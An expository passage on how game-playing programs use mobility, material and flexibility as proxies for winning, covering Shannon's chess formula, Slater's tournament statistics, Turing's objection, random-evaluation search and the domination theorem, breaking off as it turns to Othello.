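# Mobility, influence and flexibility as guides to winning in game-playing programs

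## How game programs judge a position

A game-playing program chooses a move by working out which positions its moves can lead to and picking the move that leads to the best one. In chess, Go and many other games, it cannot look ahead to the end, so it needs a way to tell good unfinished positions from bad ones. Programmers give it a proxy, a quantity that it can measure now and that tends to go with winning later. The obvious proxy is the number of pieces. Another, nearly as old, counts what a player can still do. Its simplest version is mobility, the number of moves available to a player, usually compared with the opponent's number.

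These counts are also of interest outside games. People often think that keeping options open helps almost anyone, whatever their final goals. A strategy that serves most final goals is called a convergent strategy. Programs have succeeded at games by using proxies such as mobility, but whether this shows that keeping options open is a convergent strategy depends largely on what the programs count, since "options" covers several different quantities, and on how each game is won.

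### Four games and their aims

Under the laws of chess published by the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), each player tries to win by checkmate, which means attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. If the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack, the position is stalemate and the game is a draw. Captured pieces do not count toward the result.

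Othello players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a 64-square board. A move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. Players must move if they can and otherwise lose the turn. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins, according to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*.

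Go players place stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and never move them afterwards. A player captures an opponent's stone or connected string of stones by occupying every empty crossing next to it. Under the scoring in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, players get one point for each empty crossing inside their territory and one for each stone they capture. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

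A real-time strategy game simulates a war in which both sides act simultaneously. StarCraft II is the usual example in research. According to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), to win, a player must accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. Each player normally sees only the parts of the map where they have units. Resources are limited, and *TorchCraft* (2016), a paper on a software library for research on such games, describes the crux of the strategy as how a player divides them between the economy, new technology and military units.

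### Why looking ahead is not enough

For a few games, a simple rule is known that determines who can win from any position. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives the example of Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. A program with this rule never needs to look more than one move ahead.

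Nobody knows such a rule for chess. A program could in principle try every line of play instead, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 of them, assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves a side. Many lines pass through the same positions, so the number of distinct positions is far smaller. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts it at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. Stockfish, the leading chess program, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that speed, visiting 10^47 positions would take about 6 × 10^30 years. For the original StarCraft, *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) cites an estimate of at least 10^1685 states.

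The program stops searching after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a rule that estimates as a number how good a position is for one player. A hand-built function is usually a weighted sum, in which the programmer lists features of the position, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. An exact function would need only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss, but an approximate one gives a range of values. Shannon thought a range was appropriate because players who make mistakes can win easily with an extra queen but may find it very hard to win with an extra pawn.

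Minimax search combines these numbers on the assumption that each side picks the move best for itself. Plaat has a tree small enough to do by hand. The player to move has three moves, here labelled A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function has scored the nine resulting positions from the first player's point of view:

| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score after the opponent's best reply |
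|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The first player should choose B. Moves A and C could each lead to a 6, but only if the opponent blunders.

This search is two plies deep, a ply being one move by one player, and each extra ply multiplies the work. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of 35 moves for a chess position. At ten plies that makes about 2.8 × 10^15 positions, which would take Stockfish two months to search. Programs avoid much of this work by skipping any line that a good reply has already ruled out. At best, this cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, and ten plies take a fraction of a second. Even with this reduction, a whole game of 80 plies would leave about 10^62 positions, so the program has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached.

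Monte Carlo tree search can work without an evaluation function. It plays many games from the current position to the end, with random moves in the original version, and uses the share of wins as its estimate. As it goes, it steers later games towards moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried. This steering matters because a plain average would favour move C in the table, at 4 against 3 for A and B, though a competent opponent holds C to 1. In self-play, a program trains on games it plays against itself, which allows a neural network to learn an evaluation from results, without a list of features from a programmer.

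### Shannon's formula

The first well-known evaluation function for chess is the one in Shannon's paper, and mobility is already in it. With a single letter for each difference between White's count and Black's, it comes to:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

The letters k, q, r, b, n and p stand for White's lead in kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and are negative when Black has more. Together these terms measure material, the total of a player's pieces counted at fixed values. The letters d, s and i stand for how many more doubled, backward and isolated pawns White has than Black. Such pawns are hard to defend. The letter m is White's lead in mobility, which Shannon suggests measuring as the number of legal moves. The king's value of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so losing the king counts as losing the game.

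Suppose White is a pawn down and the pieces and pawn formations are otherwise equal, but White has 38 legal moves to Black's 28. Then f = −1 + 0.1 × (38 − 28) = 0, and the formula rates the game as level. Ten extra moves make up for a pawn, five for a doubled pawn, and thirty for a knight or a bishop. A player has about thirty moves in a typical position, so if one side had a normal range of moves and the other could hardly move, the formula would put the freer side only about a knight ahead. The formula thus gives material more weight than mobility. Material was still the main factor forty years later, when Marsland described it as normally dominating all positional factors.

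A tenth of a pawn per move adds up quickly, though. At the start of a game each side has 20 legal moves. After White opens with 1.e4, moving the king's pawn two squares, White would have 30 moves if it were White's turn again, while Black still has 20. The formula therefore puts White a full pawn ahead after one move, which is much more than a chess player would give for it. The more cautious 1.e3, which moves the pawn only one square, also leads to 30 moves and so gets the same score. An appendix to the paper lists further features that belong in a proper evaluation function, including pawns in the centre, which would distinguish the two openings. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates, offered the formula only as an illustration, and wanted experiments to settle the values.

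The formula also fails in the middle of an exchange, whatever its weights. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for one ply, and a score computed then is meaningless. Shannon therefore wanted the formula applied only in quiet positions, with search handling captures and threats. He also wanted its terms to measure effects likely to outlast the moves the program had calculated, so mobility should count only if it lasts beyond them.

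For decades, chess programmers wrote their evaluation functions by hand. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces part of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation for the middle of the game, which adds separate terms for mobility, threats and space to the values of the pieces. The Stockfish developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and the program has relied on neural networks since, so no line of its code now gives the value of a move.

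### What "mobility" can mean

Stockfish's old code kept mobility separate from threats and space for good reason, because at least four different things are called mobility or freedom, and a player can have much of one and little of another in the same position.

Shannon's formula counts legal moves, which are different from attacked squares. A pawn on e4 attacks d5 and f5, but unless it can capture something, it can only move forward to e5, which it does not attack. Under FIDE's laws, a piece also attacks a square even if it cannot move there because doing so would expose its own king. For example, a knight standing between its king and an enemy rook has no legal moves, but it still attacks up to eight squares, none of which the enemy king may enter.

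Neither number measures how many useful plans remain open, which is what flexibility means here. Shannon describes a rook on e1 that cannot leave its back rank because the opponent threatens mate on c1. The rook may have many legal moves up the board, but all of them lose. The appendix lists such cases under "commitments, attacks and options", separately from mobility. The extreme case is zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse and the player would rather pass. Chess does not allow passing, but Shannon points out that if it did, White could always get at least a draw. Either White has a winning first move, or White passes and gives Black the mirror image of the same position, in which Black has no winning move either. The formula would value the right to pass at a tenth of a pawn, because it adds one move to the count, but in zugzwang that right could decide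 the game.

Restricting the opponent is different from gaining moves, but the formula uses only the difference between the two sides' move counts, so it scores ten moves gained the same as ten taken away. In chess, leaving the opponent with no legal move is checkmate if their king is under attack. Otherwise it is stalemate, which turns a win into a draw. In Othello a player with no legal move passes, so it can be better to leave the opponent one bad move than none. Rose's *Rules and notation*, from the opening chapters of an Othello textbook, gives an example in which a novice playing White flips seven discs at once, which looks like progress because the player with more discs at the end wins. Black's reply leaves White only one legal move, to the square diagonally next to a corner. White has to play it, and Black takes the corner.

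### Secure gains

Corners are valuable in Othello because nobody can flip a disc there. A corner disc is therefore a secure gain, an advantage that will still count at the end of the game whatever the opponent does. Discs that the corner protects are also safe, and Othello players call all of these stable discs. The counterpart in Go is territory, empty points so firmly surrounded that they will count for one player at the end. Stones also have influence over empty areas that nobody yet controls, but influence scores nothing until a player turns it into territory or captures.

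Material in chess is also a proxy for winning, since a player who is a queen ahead can still be checkmated. But an advantage in material tends to last longer than one in mobility, because a lost queen does not come back unless a pawn reaches the far side of the board.

Mobility can vanish in one ply. Shannon played a few games against a strategy that picked legal moves at random, and printed one that ended in checkmate on Black's fourth move. Just before the mate, material was level and White, the random player, had 30 moves (again counted as if it were White's turn), which is as many as a player normally has. The mate reduced that count to zero.

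StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, keeps a running score for each player that adds up unspent resources, completed upgrades, and the units and buildings the player has or is producing. Vinyals and colleagues offered this score as a training signal alongside the final result, which was what they cared about, and reported that it correlates with winning only "to some extent". The score rises when a player mines more and falls when the player loses something, but it does not change when the player spends. Unspent minerals, which could still become almost anything, count the same as a barracks bought for that amount, so keeping options open neither raises nor lowers the score.

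Legal moves are the easiest of these quantities to count from the record of a past game. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (Slater, 1950) addressed the subject in the same year that Shannon's paper appeared.

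## Do players with more moves available win more often?

In chess, the eventual winner usually has more legal moves than the loser, according to two counts of tournament games made more than seventy years apart. But having more moves predicts the result only weakly, and people have argued since the first count about whether it helps cause the win or just tends to accompany it.

### Slater's tournament games

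Slater, a British psychiatrist, thought that Shannon's list of features could be cut to three: material, pawn structure and "function", which he largely identified with mobility. He picked 78 games that one side had won by move 40, from five master tournaments and two world championship matches played between 1914 and the 1930s. He then averaged the number of legal moves for winners and losers as the games went on. Both averages rose as the players brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The winners' average was consistently higher, and the gap grew.

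Some of that growth is bound to happen, because a winner has often captured more pieces and a checkmated player has no moves at all. So Slater also looked at games where material was still level at move 20. He gave each kind of position a value

f(P) = (w − b) / (w + d + b),

where w, d and b are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins that followed from it. A value of 0.2 means that White won 20 more games than Black out of every 100. From 380 games he found that this value rose with White's advantage in mobility, M, roughly along a straight line:

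f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

The online copy of the paper garbles the definition of M. Slater says that M runs from −1 to +1, which fits the difference between the two players' move counts divided by their sum, so the examples here assume that definition. If White has 35 moves and Black has 30, M is 5/65, or about 0.077, and f(P) is about 0.21, which means White should win about 21 more games than Black in every hundred. With the counts reversed, Black should win about four more than White. The line can hold only for moderate differences, because at 38 moves against 11 it already predicts that White will win every game.

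The sample is also not entirely clear. Slater gives the total as 380 games but elsewhere mentions 350, in 98 of which a player had won material by move 20.

The constant 0.086 is White's lead when both sides have the same number of moves, which presumably comes from moving first. It is close to White's lead in a thousand master games of the late nineteenth century, of which White won 422 and Black 322 (de Groot, *Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978).

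Slater also valued an extra pawn at move 20, at +0.27 if White had it and −0.21 if Black did. On average, then, a pawn shifts the result by about 0.24. Five extra moves in the example shift it by 0.13, so one move is worth about a tenth of a pawn, the weight Shannon had guessed. The comparison is only rough, because Slater did not hold mobility constant when he valued the pawn, and a player may have given up some mobility to win it.

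### How large the differences usually are

De Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess player, counted the legal moves in about 350 positions, mostly from a collection of annotated games. The average rose from 20 at the first move to about 40 around move 17, then fell slowly. He put the average over a whole game at 32.3. Between moves 21 and 25, half of the counts lay between about 32 and 43. If White is at the top of that range and Black at the bottom, Slater's line gives 0.33, slightly more than Slater found for an extra pawn, so differences of ordinary size can matter. De Groot sorted his positions by move number and colour, not by result, so we cannot tell from his counts whether the winners had more moves.

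The average number of legal moves hardly depends on how good the players are. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) compared championship games, online games between strong players, and online games between beginners. All three groups averaged about 30 legal moves, with a standard deviation of about 12. This does not count against Slater, who measured one player's lead over the other, because an average over both players does not show that lead.

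*Statistical analysis of chess games* (Barthelemy, 2023) averaged each side's legal moves over 2,977 games from the 2021 World Rapid and Blitz Championships, plotting the games White won separately from those Black won. The winner generally finished with more legal moves available. White starts with the advantage, and in games that Black won, Black caught up at around ply 30, or move 15.

Barthelemy suggests that winners may have more moves available because they have more pieces, or because they have placed an equal number of pieces better. His curves do not separate these two causes. Slater's sample was much smaller, but it is better evidence that mobility goes with winning even without a material advantage, because he required equal material.

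In one of Barthelemy's examples, a player gave up material for mobility. At the 2022 Chess Olympiad, van Foreest, playing Black against Mchedlishvili, put a rook where White could take it in exchange for a less valuable piece. The exchange opened a long diagonal and increased Black's number of legal moves, and Stockfish evaluated White's position as basically lost. The extra squares may have won the game, or where the diagonal led may have mattered more, and a count of moves cannot distinguish between these explanations.

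A count of available moves also doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones, as in Shannon's example of the rook that cannot leave its back rank. Chacoma and Billoni used Stockfish to analyse a position in which White's best move was a rook move that attacked both king and queen. It left White about three pawns ahead, while the second-best move left White four pawns behind.

### How well mobility predicts the result

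Slater tested his measure, M, by using it to sort games into White wins, draws and Black wins. He wrote that random sorting would give a misclassification rate of 89 points per hundred games if the three results were equally common. Ranking the games by M at move 20 lowered the rate to 63, and adding material to M lowered it to 55.

He did not explain the points, but 89 would fit a penalty of one point for confusing a draw with a win or a loss and two points for confusing a win with a loss. Of the nine equally likely pairs of guess and result, three are right, four are wrong by one step and two are wrong by two steps, which makes eight points for nine games, or about 89 per hundred. Someone who knew nothing about the games could score 67 by calling every one a draw. Mobility alone was only slightly better at 63, although a sorting by M that called more games drawn might have lowered that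 score.

Slater called the efficiency "rather low" and doubted that anyone could raise it much without subjective judgement. Part of the error comes from the players, who lose drawn positions and fail to convert winning ones. He estimated from Alekhine's notes on tournament games that such mistakes alone accounted for 40 points per hundred. If so, even a perfect judge of the position at move 20 would often have predicted the wrong result.

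Slater found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space, which he defined as the number of squares in the opponent's half of the board that a player can deny to the opponent for at least one move. He concluded that the two were "nearly identical", which is a bit strong, since a correlation of 0.83 means that either one accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other. But the correlation is high enough that it is hard to tell from results alone which one helps a player win.

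Hartmann (1987) took 62,965 positions from grandmaster games, computed ten features for each, some of them common in evaluation functions, and compared the averages for winners and losers. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland report in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that material mattered most, that the other features together contributed about as much as material did, and that a lead of 1.5 pawns was decisive. Hartmann himself thought the method was excellent for testing whether a feature was relevant but unreliable for judging its importance relative to the others. One reason to agree is that a single good move can raise several features at once. For example, moving a rook to a file without pawns gives it more legal moves and control of more squares, so comparing averages one feature at a time counts the benefit of that move twice.

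### Turing's laundry

Slater presented his paper at a London conference in September 1950. Alan Turing was not a scheduled speaker, but he made two extended contributions, according to Hodges in *Conference on Information theory*. The second was on Slater's talk and appears in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers, Turing and others.

Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that this meant a player should try to maximise it. Suppose a study of men in various positions found that the successful ones sent more shirts to the wash. It would be a mistake to conclude that sending many shirts each week is a way to get ahead.

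Counting available moves can favour a weaker move as early as the second move of a chess game. After 1.e4 e5, White has 29 legal moves. The usual 2.Nf3 brings out a knight and attacks a pawn, but the knight gets in the way of White's queen and one of White's own pawns, so White would have only 27 moves if it were White's turn again. After 2.Qh5, White would have 39. A program that maximised its move count one move ahead would therefore rate 2.Qh5 much higher, although it is a beginner's attack. Black can defend against it and then chase the queen while bringing out pieces.

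Two other speakers had objections from chess practice. The engineer F. L. Stumpers said that stressing mobility too much would take chess back to the classical school of Siegbert Tarrasch, whose ideas Réti, Euwe and Alekhine had challenged in the 1920s. His example was Alekhine's Defence, in which Black moves a knight around the board without gaining any mobility. The statistician I. J. Good agreed with Shannon that a program should examine forcing moves first and use mobility only to judge the quiet positions that remained.

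A program that tried only to restrict its opponent would rate almost any check, however pointless, as a huge success for one ply. In the small sample of positions with the king in check that de Groot set aside, the player had 3.8 legal moves on average, against more than 30 in a normal position. Slater had cited the danger of a series of checks as evidence for mobility, because checks leave the opponent so few moves. In his reply, he agreed with Good that a program must analyse forcing lines to five or six moves or more.

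### What timing can prove

Slater did not accept Turing's laundry argument, which he took to mean that strategic advantage causes mobility and not the other way round. He answered that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before strategic advantage can be detected in other ways. He also pointed out that mobility is the criterion for winning, since a checkmated player has no moves. He thought the low opinion of mobility among the modern masters Stumpers cited might be a passing fashion.

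If Slater is right about the order of events, and material is still level at move 20, a lead in moves at that point cannot be the result of later captures. But a third factor, the player's skill, could still cause both the lead and the win. Better players tend to put their pieces on squares where they have more moves, and they also win for other reasons, such as noticing threats sooner. Their greater mobility would then come before the win without causing it.

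What counts as "before other signs" also depends on which signs are measured. Slater left out pawn structure because he had no good scale for it, so an advantage there could have come earlier without showing up in his figures. He gave no numbers for the claim about timing in his reply.

Even if mobility helps to cause wins, Turing's warning still applies. The masters in Slater's sample chose their moves for many reasons, and extra mobility was usually a by-product of moves that were good in other ways. A program that chooses moves only for their mobility will reach positions that masters avoid, and the statistics are little guide to those positions. Slater's proposal was more cautious than the one Turing attacked. He suggested dealing with immediate tactics first, then maximising the difference in mobility over a series of moves, and thought that such a program might play tolerable strategic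 chess. Turing replied that nobody can foresee mobility many moves ahead.

Later chess programmers had much the same argument. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, an article in the *ICCA Journal*, argues that mobility is not fundamental, even though several definitions of it correlate strongly with good positions and with winning. It proposes other definitions as more useful and argues that an extensive second-order analysis of mobility is not worth the effort. In a newsgroup thread started by King (1997), *Mobility in evaluation functions*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, said he believed that high mobility is a result of winning and that maximising it does not produce wins.

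### A game where the correlation reverses

Slater speculated that an advantage in mobility would matter in many other games, "from draughts to war". Chess variants are a convenient test because they keep the pieces but change the aim. *The Antichess Degenerate Curve*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, plots results against the number of legal moves in two variants, using games played on the site in October 2021. In racing kings, where players race their kings to the far side of the board, players with more legal moves won more often.

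The relation was different in antichess, where players must capture when they can and win by getting rid of all their pieces. Having only one or two moves was still fairly bad, often because the player was being forced into a string of captures, but players with a great many moves also tended to lose. According to the same blog post, antichess grandmasters avoid giving up pieces in order to keep their number of moves high, so it isn't enough to explain these losses by saying that players with more moves have more pieces left to lose. The negative correlation comes mainly from weaker players, who make up most of the sample and often fail to win positions that Stockfish rates as winning for them. A beginner who learned from these statistics would try to have fewer moves, the opposite of what the experts do.

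### Changing the program

A more direct test of whether mobility causes wins is to add a mobility term to a program's evaluation function, change nothing else, and see whether the program wins more. In the 1997 thread, King remembered reading an estimate that such a term was worth "about a ply", meaning that a program with the term would do quite well against a copy that lacked it but searched one ply deeper. Without the term, King's own program, Francesca, was often slowly squeezed until it lost. With it, Francesca played more interesting chess, but the two versions scored almost the same on a standard set of test positions.

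Hyatt had tried mobility for all the pieces in Crafty, disliked the result and kept it only for bishops. He thought a rook on an open file was a better guide than the number of squares it could reach. Another programmer in the thread, Valavan Manohararajah, had also gone back to bishops only, after seeing the program make strange queen and rook moves just to raise the count. King wondered whether strange moves were always bad, but admitted not being a good enough player to tell.

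## Why more choices help a player who cannot see to the end

The effect of adding a mobility term to a working chess program is hard to isolate because many other parts of the program also affect its play. Beal and Smith (1994) removed nearly all of them. Their program searched ahead in the usual way but gave each position at the end of the search a random number instead of an evaluation. It played random moves with a one-ply search, but rapidly became stronger as the search deepened.

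Beal and Smith controlled for the possibility that the deeper searches were just finding checkmates, according to Gerd Isenberg in the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*. The opponent searched to the same depth and could also find mates, but it scored every other position as zero and so chose at random when it found no mate. It lost badly, and more so at greater depths. The *ICCA Journal* published the experiment, and a 1994 editorial in the journal called the random scores "much, much better" than picking random legal moves.

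Random scores can be much better than no scores and still much worse than counting the pieces. In *Questions for the Stockfish team* (2010), a thread among chess programmers, Daniel Shawul gave the program Scorpio random scores and played 300 games against TSCP, a deliberately simple program with an ordinary evaluation function. Scorpio scored 7 points. In the one win that Shawul printed, it searched about twice as deep as TSCP, gave away material, and was losing until TSCP allowed a mate. Shawul concluded that the random numbers contributed nothing and that scoring every position as zero might even work better. Álvaro Begué, another programmer in the thread, expected random scores to beat zeros. Beal and Smith had made that comparison, and Shawul's games do not contradict their result.

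### How random scores favour choice

According to *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search* (Althoefer and Heuser, 2005), Beal and Smith conjectured that random scores lead the search to positions with more mobility. The reason is that the highest of several random numbers tends to rise, and the lowest to fall, as more are drawn. If n numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest averages n/(n + 1) and the lowest 1/(n + 1). These averages are 0.67 and 0.33 for two numbers, 0.86 and 0.14 for six, and 0.97 and 0.03 for thirty. Minimax takes the highest score where the player is to move and the lowest where the opponent is, so the number of available moves affects the result even though the scores are random.

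Suppose White searches two plies and has two moves. Move A leaves Black 2 replies and move B leaves 6, so the search ends in eight positions, each with its own random score. Black would answer either move with the reply that has the lowest score, so White avoids the move that allows the lowest of all eight scores. Each position is equally likely to have that score, so it comes after B with probability 6/8, and White plays A 75% of the time. In general, White prefers a move that leaves q₁ replies to one that leaves q₂ with probability q₂/(q₁ + q₂).

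When a two-ply search uses random scores, a small difference in the number of replies has only a weak effect on its choice of move. A move that leaves 28 replies beats one that leaves 32 only 53% of the time. The effect is much larger for checks, because they leave so few replies. If White has 30 moves, of which 29 leave Black 30 replies each and one is a check that leaves four, the search plays the check about 60% of the time. A player choosing at random would play it 3% of the time. The search also mildly favors capturing a queen, since this removes the queen's moves from Black's replies.

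At the third ply, White picks the move with the highest score after each black reply. The more moves White has to choose from, the higher that score tends to be.

Searching with random scores differs from putting a count of moves into the evaluation function, which measures mobility only in the positions where the search stops. Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, a published reply to a reader's question, pointed out that random scores reflect the number of moves at every depth of the search, and guessed that they might do better than the count in very deep searches. Turing had objected to Slater that nobody can foresee mobility many moves ahead. A search with random scores takes account of mobility as far ahead as the search reaches, though very noisily.

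Beal expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, with a qualification for Go, where both players can usually play on any empty crossing. They therefore have almost the same number of moves, and that number shrinks steadily whoever is winning. Beal thought random scores might help in Go if the program added the number of stones captured, but had not tried it. Althoefer and Heuser report that Rolle got mixed results from randomising the evaluations in several simpler games, including Domineering, in which players take turns placing dominoes on a grid.

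### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner showed in *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (1995) that if a chess move is better the more it restricts the opponent, a two-ply search on random scores plays better than a one-ply search. Their later paper, *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001), covers searches of any depth.

It compares two moves, n₁ and n₂, by the positions that can follow them. Move n₁ dominates n₂ if, at every depth, the opponent has no more choice after n₁ than after n₂, and the player has no less. Write χ(r) for the number of legal moves in position r. For every position r₁ that can follow n₁ and every position r₂ at the same depth after n₂, domination requires:

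- χ(r₁) ≤ χ(r₂) if the opponent is to move
- χ(r₁) ≥ χ(r₂) if the player is to move

Let prob(n) be the probability that minimax on random scores selects move n. The domination theorem states that if n₁ dominates n₂, then prob(n₁) ≥ prob(n₂), and the inequality is strict if any of the numbers of moves differ. The proof changes the number of moves at one depth at a time and shows that each change makes the favoured move more likely to be selected.

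In one of Levene and Fenner's examples, move a leaves the opponent 2 replies and the player 3 moves after each. Move b leaves the opponent 3 replies and the player 2 moves after each. Both lead to six final positions, but a dominates b because it gives the player more choices and the opponent fewer. If the only possible scores are 1 and 2, minimax rates a at least as high as b 90% of the time, and b at least as high as a 56% of the time. These percentages add up to more than 100 because ties count in both. With finely graded scores, ties disappear and minimax chooses a about 75% of the time.

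The theorem assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move have the same number of legal moves. This is not true of chess, where one reply may be a check and the next a quiet move, but Levene and Fenner consider the assumption a reasonable way of averaging. They also give finished games random scores, so the result does not depend on recognising checkmate.

The theorem does not imply that the favoured moves are good. Levene and Fenner need a further premise for that, which they call the mobility assumption: a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choice and the less it restricts the player's own later choice. The theorem would still hold in a game where this assumption was false and the program kept choosing bad moves. They support the assumption with the link Hartmann found between mobility and winning in grandmaster games, but Turing's laundry objection applies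 to that evidence as well.

Beal and Smith's experiment is better evidence because their program had no chess knowledge, apart from recognising mates, that could have led it to mobile positions for other reasons. If its random scores did steer it towards mobility, this helped it win, at least against an opponent that moved at random.

### Where the theorem stops

Minimax is more likely to select a move that dominates, but domination is not necessary for this. Levene and Fenner change their example so that b leaves the opponent only 1 reply, still followed by 2 moves for the player. Now b restricts the opponent more and a leaves the player more choice, so neither dominates. Minimax is slightly more likely to select a when there are two possible scores, but more likely to select b when there are three or more. The theory therefore gives no fixed rule for weighing the player's freedom against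 the opponent's. Most pairs of moves in a real game probably require such a rule, because domination has to hold at every depth.

Searching deeper does not necessarily help either. A move that dominates another in a three-ply search may no longer do so at five plies, and a good move can become less likely to be chosen for a while as the search deepens. Levene and Fenner prove that a deeper search plays better, but only under a "strong mobility assumption". Every move must be either good or bad, and further down the game tree, the player must have much more choice after good moves than after bad ones, and the opponent much less. This comes close to assuming that mobility is the same as good play. The proof also requires the deeper search to go at least two plies further and the random scores to have a wide enough range.

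In earlier theoretical work, Nau (1983) described a large class of games in which deeper search consistently makes decisions worse. Models of this kind usually gave every position the same number of moves, and Levene and Fenner suspect that this partly explains the result. That assumption would also remove the effect they study, because random scores would then favour no move over any other at any depth.

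However, uniformity cannot be the whole explanation. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) examines a board-splitting game in which every position offers the same number of moves, and finds that a better evaluation function removes the problem. Beal's *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999) gives another reason why search works in practice. Positions that follow from the same position tend to have the same true value, and deeper search improves evaluations in a model that includes this clustering. The success of ordinary chess programs, which have informative scores, is therefore not in itself evidence for the value of having more choices.

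### What a perfect player would gain

There is a more basic objection to valuing choice. Under perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and its value is simply the value of the best move. If the moves have values v₁ to vₙ, the position is worth

V = max(v₁, …, vₙ),

and an extra move changes V only if it is better than all the others. A player with one legal move that wins is winning, and a player with forty that all lose is losing. Someone who knew the true values would need to look only one ply ahead and would have no use for a count of moves.

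The objection holds only for a player who knows the values. Suppose that each move independently has a 5% chance of being a winning one. A player with 10 moves then has a 40% chance of having at least one winning move, and a player with 40 moves has an 87% chance. A player who cannot work out which moves win can still take a large number of moves as evidence that the position is good. The clustering that Beal describes weakens this evidence, because in a badly lost position usually all 40 moves lose.

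For extra choices to help, the player must also have some ability to recognise a good move. In the same example, a player who picks at random has a 5% chance of playing a winning move whether there are 10 moves or 40. Beal and Smith's program could at least recognise a mate within its search, which may be how its extra mobility led to wins.

Having more choices can also help because opponents make mistakes. Begué's example is noughts and crosses, where every first move leads to a draw under perfect play. A program that searches to the end of the game but gives each draw a random value usually starts in the centre, and tends to leave itself more options and its opponent fewer. This gains nothing against a perfect opponent, but may well win some games against a person.

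Restricting the opponent is not always the best way to provoke a mistake. An opponent whose only legal reply draws cannot make a mistake, while one who chooses at random among twenty replies, of which one draws and the rest lose, will lose 19 times out of 20. Against a weak opponent, the important quantity is the proportion of replies that are mistakes, which counting legal moves does not measure.

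Hidden information is another exception. A player who cannot see what the opponent is preparing may need to keep several answers available, no matter how well they calculate.

Althoefer and Heuser studied limited calculation in SlideThree, a one-player puzzle in which the player slides blocks of three tiles on a four-by-four board to put nine numbered tiles in order. A computer had already found the shortest solution from all 11.6 million positions. They took six rough rules for estimating the distance to the solution, added random noise to each, and tested them on 1,068 positions that were 14 moves from the end. When the program searched four moves deep, adding the right amount of noise helped it solve significantly more positions with four of the six rules. When it searched five or six moves deep, noise helped with all six rules.

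One proposed reason is that noise breaks ties in a useful way. If one move leads to three positions tied for the best estimate and another leads to only one, adding a little noise to the estimates makes the program choose the first of these moves three times out of four. This favours moves with several promising continuations, which is closer to flexibility than to mobility. But the noise also stops the program from cycling through the same positions, so more choice may explain only part of the improvement.

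### A test with exact answers

The endgame of king and rook against king is small enough for a database to hold the exact value of every position. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko used a database of 28,056 positions, not counting reflections and rotations of the board. It gives the number of moves White needs to force mate, at most 16. They added random errors to these numbers and had White play out all 25,233 unfinished winning positions against perfect defence, with searches of up to 32 plies. The program could detect when it was about to lose its rook or give stalemate, but could not detect mate.

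With errors of about a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without search, as expected from the perfect-play objection. With larger errors, up to just under three moves, deeper search improved White's play until it levelled off. With errors of five or twenty moves, the scores contained almost no information, and White could not mate within the 50 moves allowed.

That failure is a reason not to expect too much from Beal and Smith's effect. A rook forces mate by confining the king, and a search on random scores should favour positions that leave the black king few squares, yet this was not enough. One possible reason is that the endgame has so few positions that, in a deep search, White's different moves lead to many of the same ones, with the same scores. Levene and Fenner treat all final positions as distinct. White also faced an opponent that never made a mistake.

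Sadikov and colleagues also found that search made the scores too optimistic, because White kept choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates of the distance to mate. The same best-of-n effect favours mobility, but here it shifted all the scores by roughly the same amount, so it hardly changed their order. It favours one move over another only when the moves lead to different numbers of choices.

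At a single ply, evaluation errors alone make extra moves look only slightly more valuable. Suppose a chess program's evaluations have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one pawn, and all of a player's moves are equally good. On average, the best-looking of 30 moves will seem 2.04 pawns better than it is, and the best-looking of 40 will seem 2.16 pawns better. Ten extra moves therefore add about an eighth of a pawn, compared with a full pawn in Shannon's formula. If ten extra moves are worth a pawn, most of that value must come from the chance that some of them are good.

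## Othello: having moves matters more than having discs

The player with more discs at the end wins Othello, but a player who collects discs early usually loses. In Othello, the player with more discs often has fewer moves, whereas in chess a player with more pieces generally has more moves as well, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters.

### How discs cost moves

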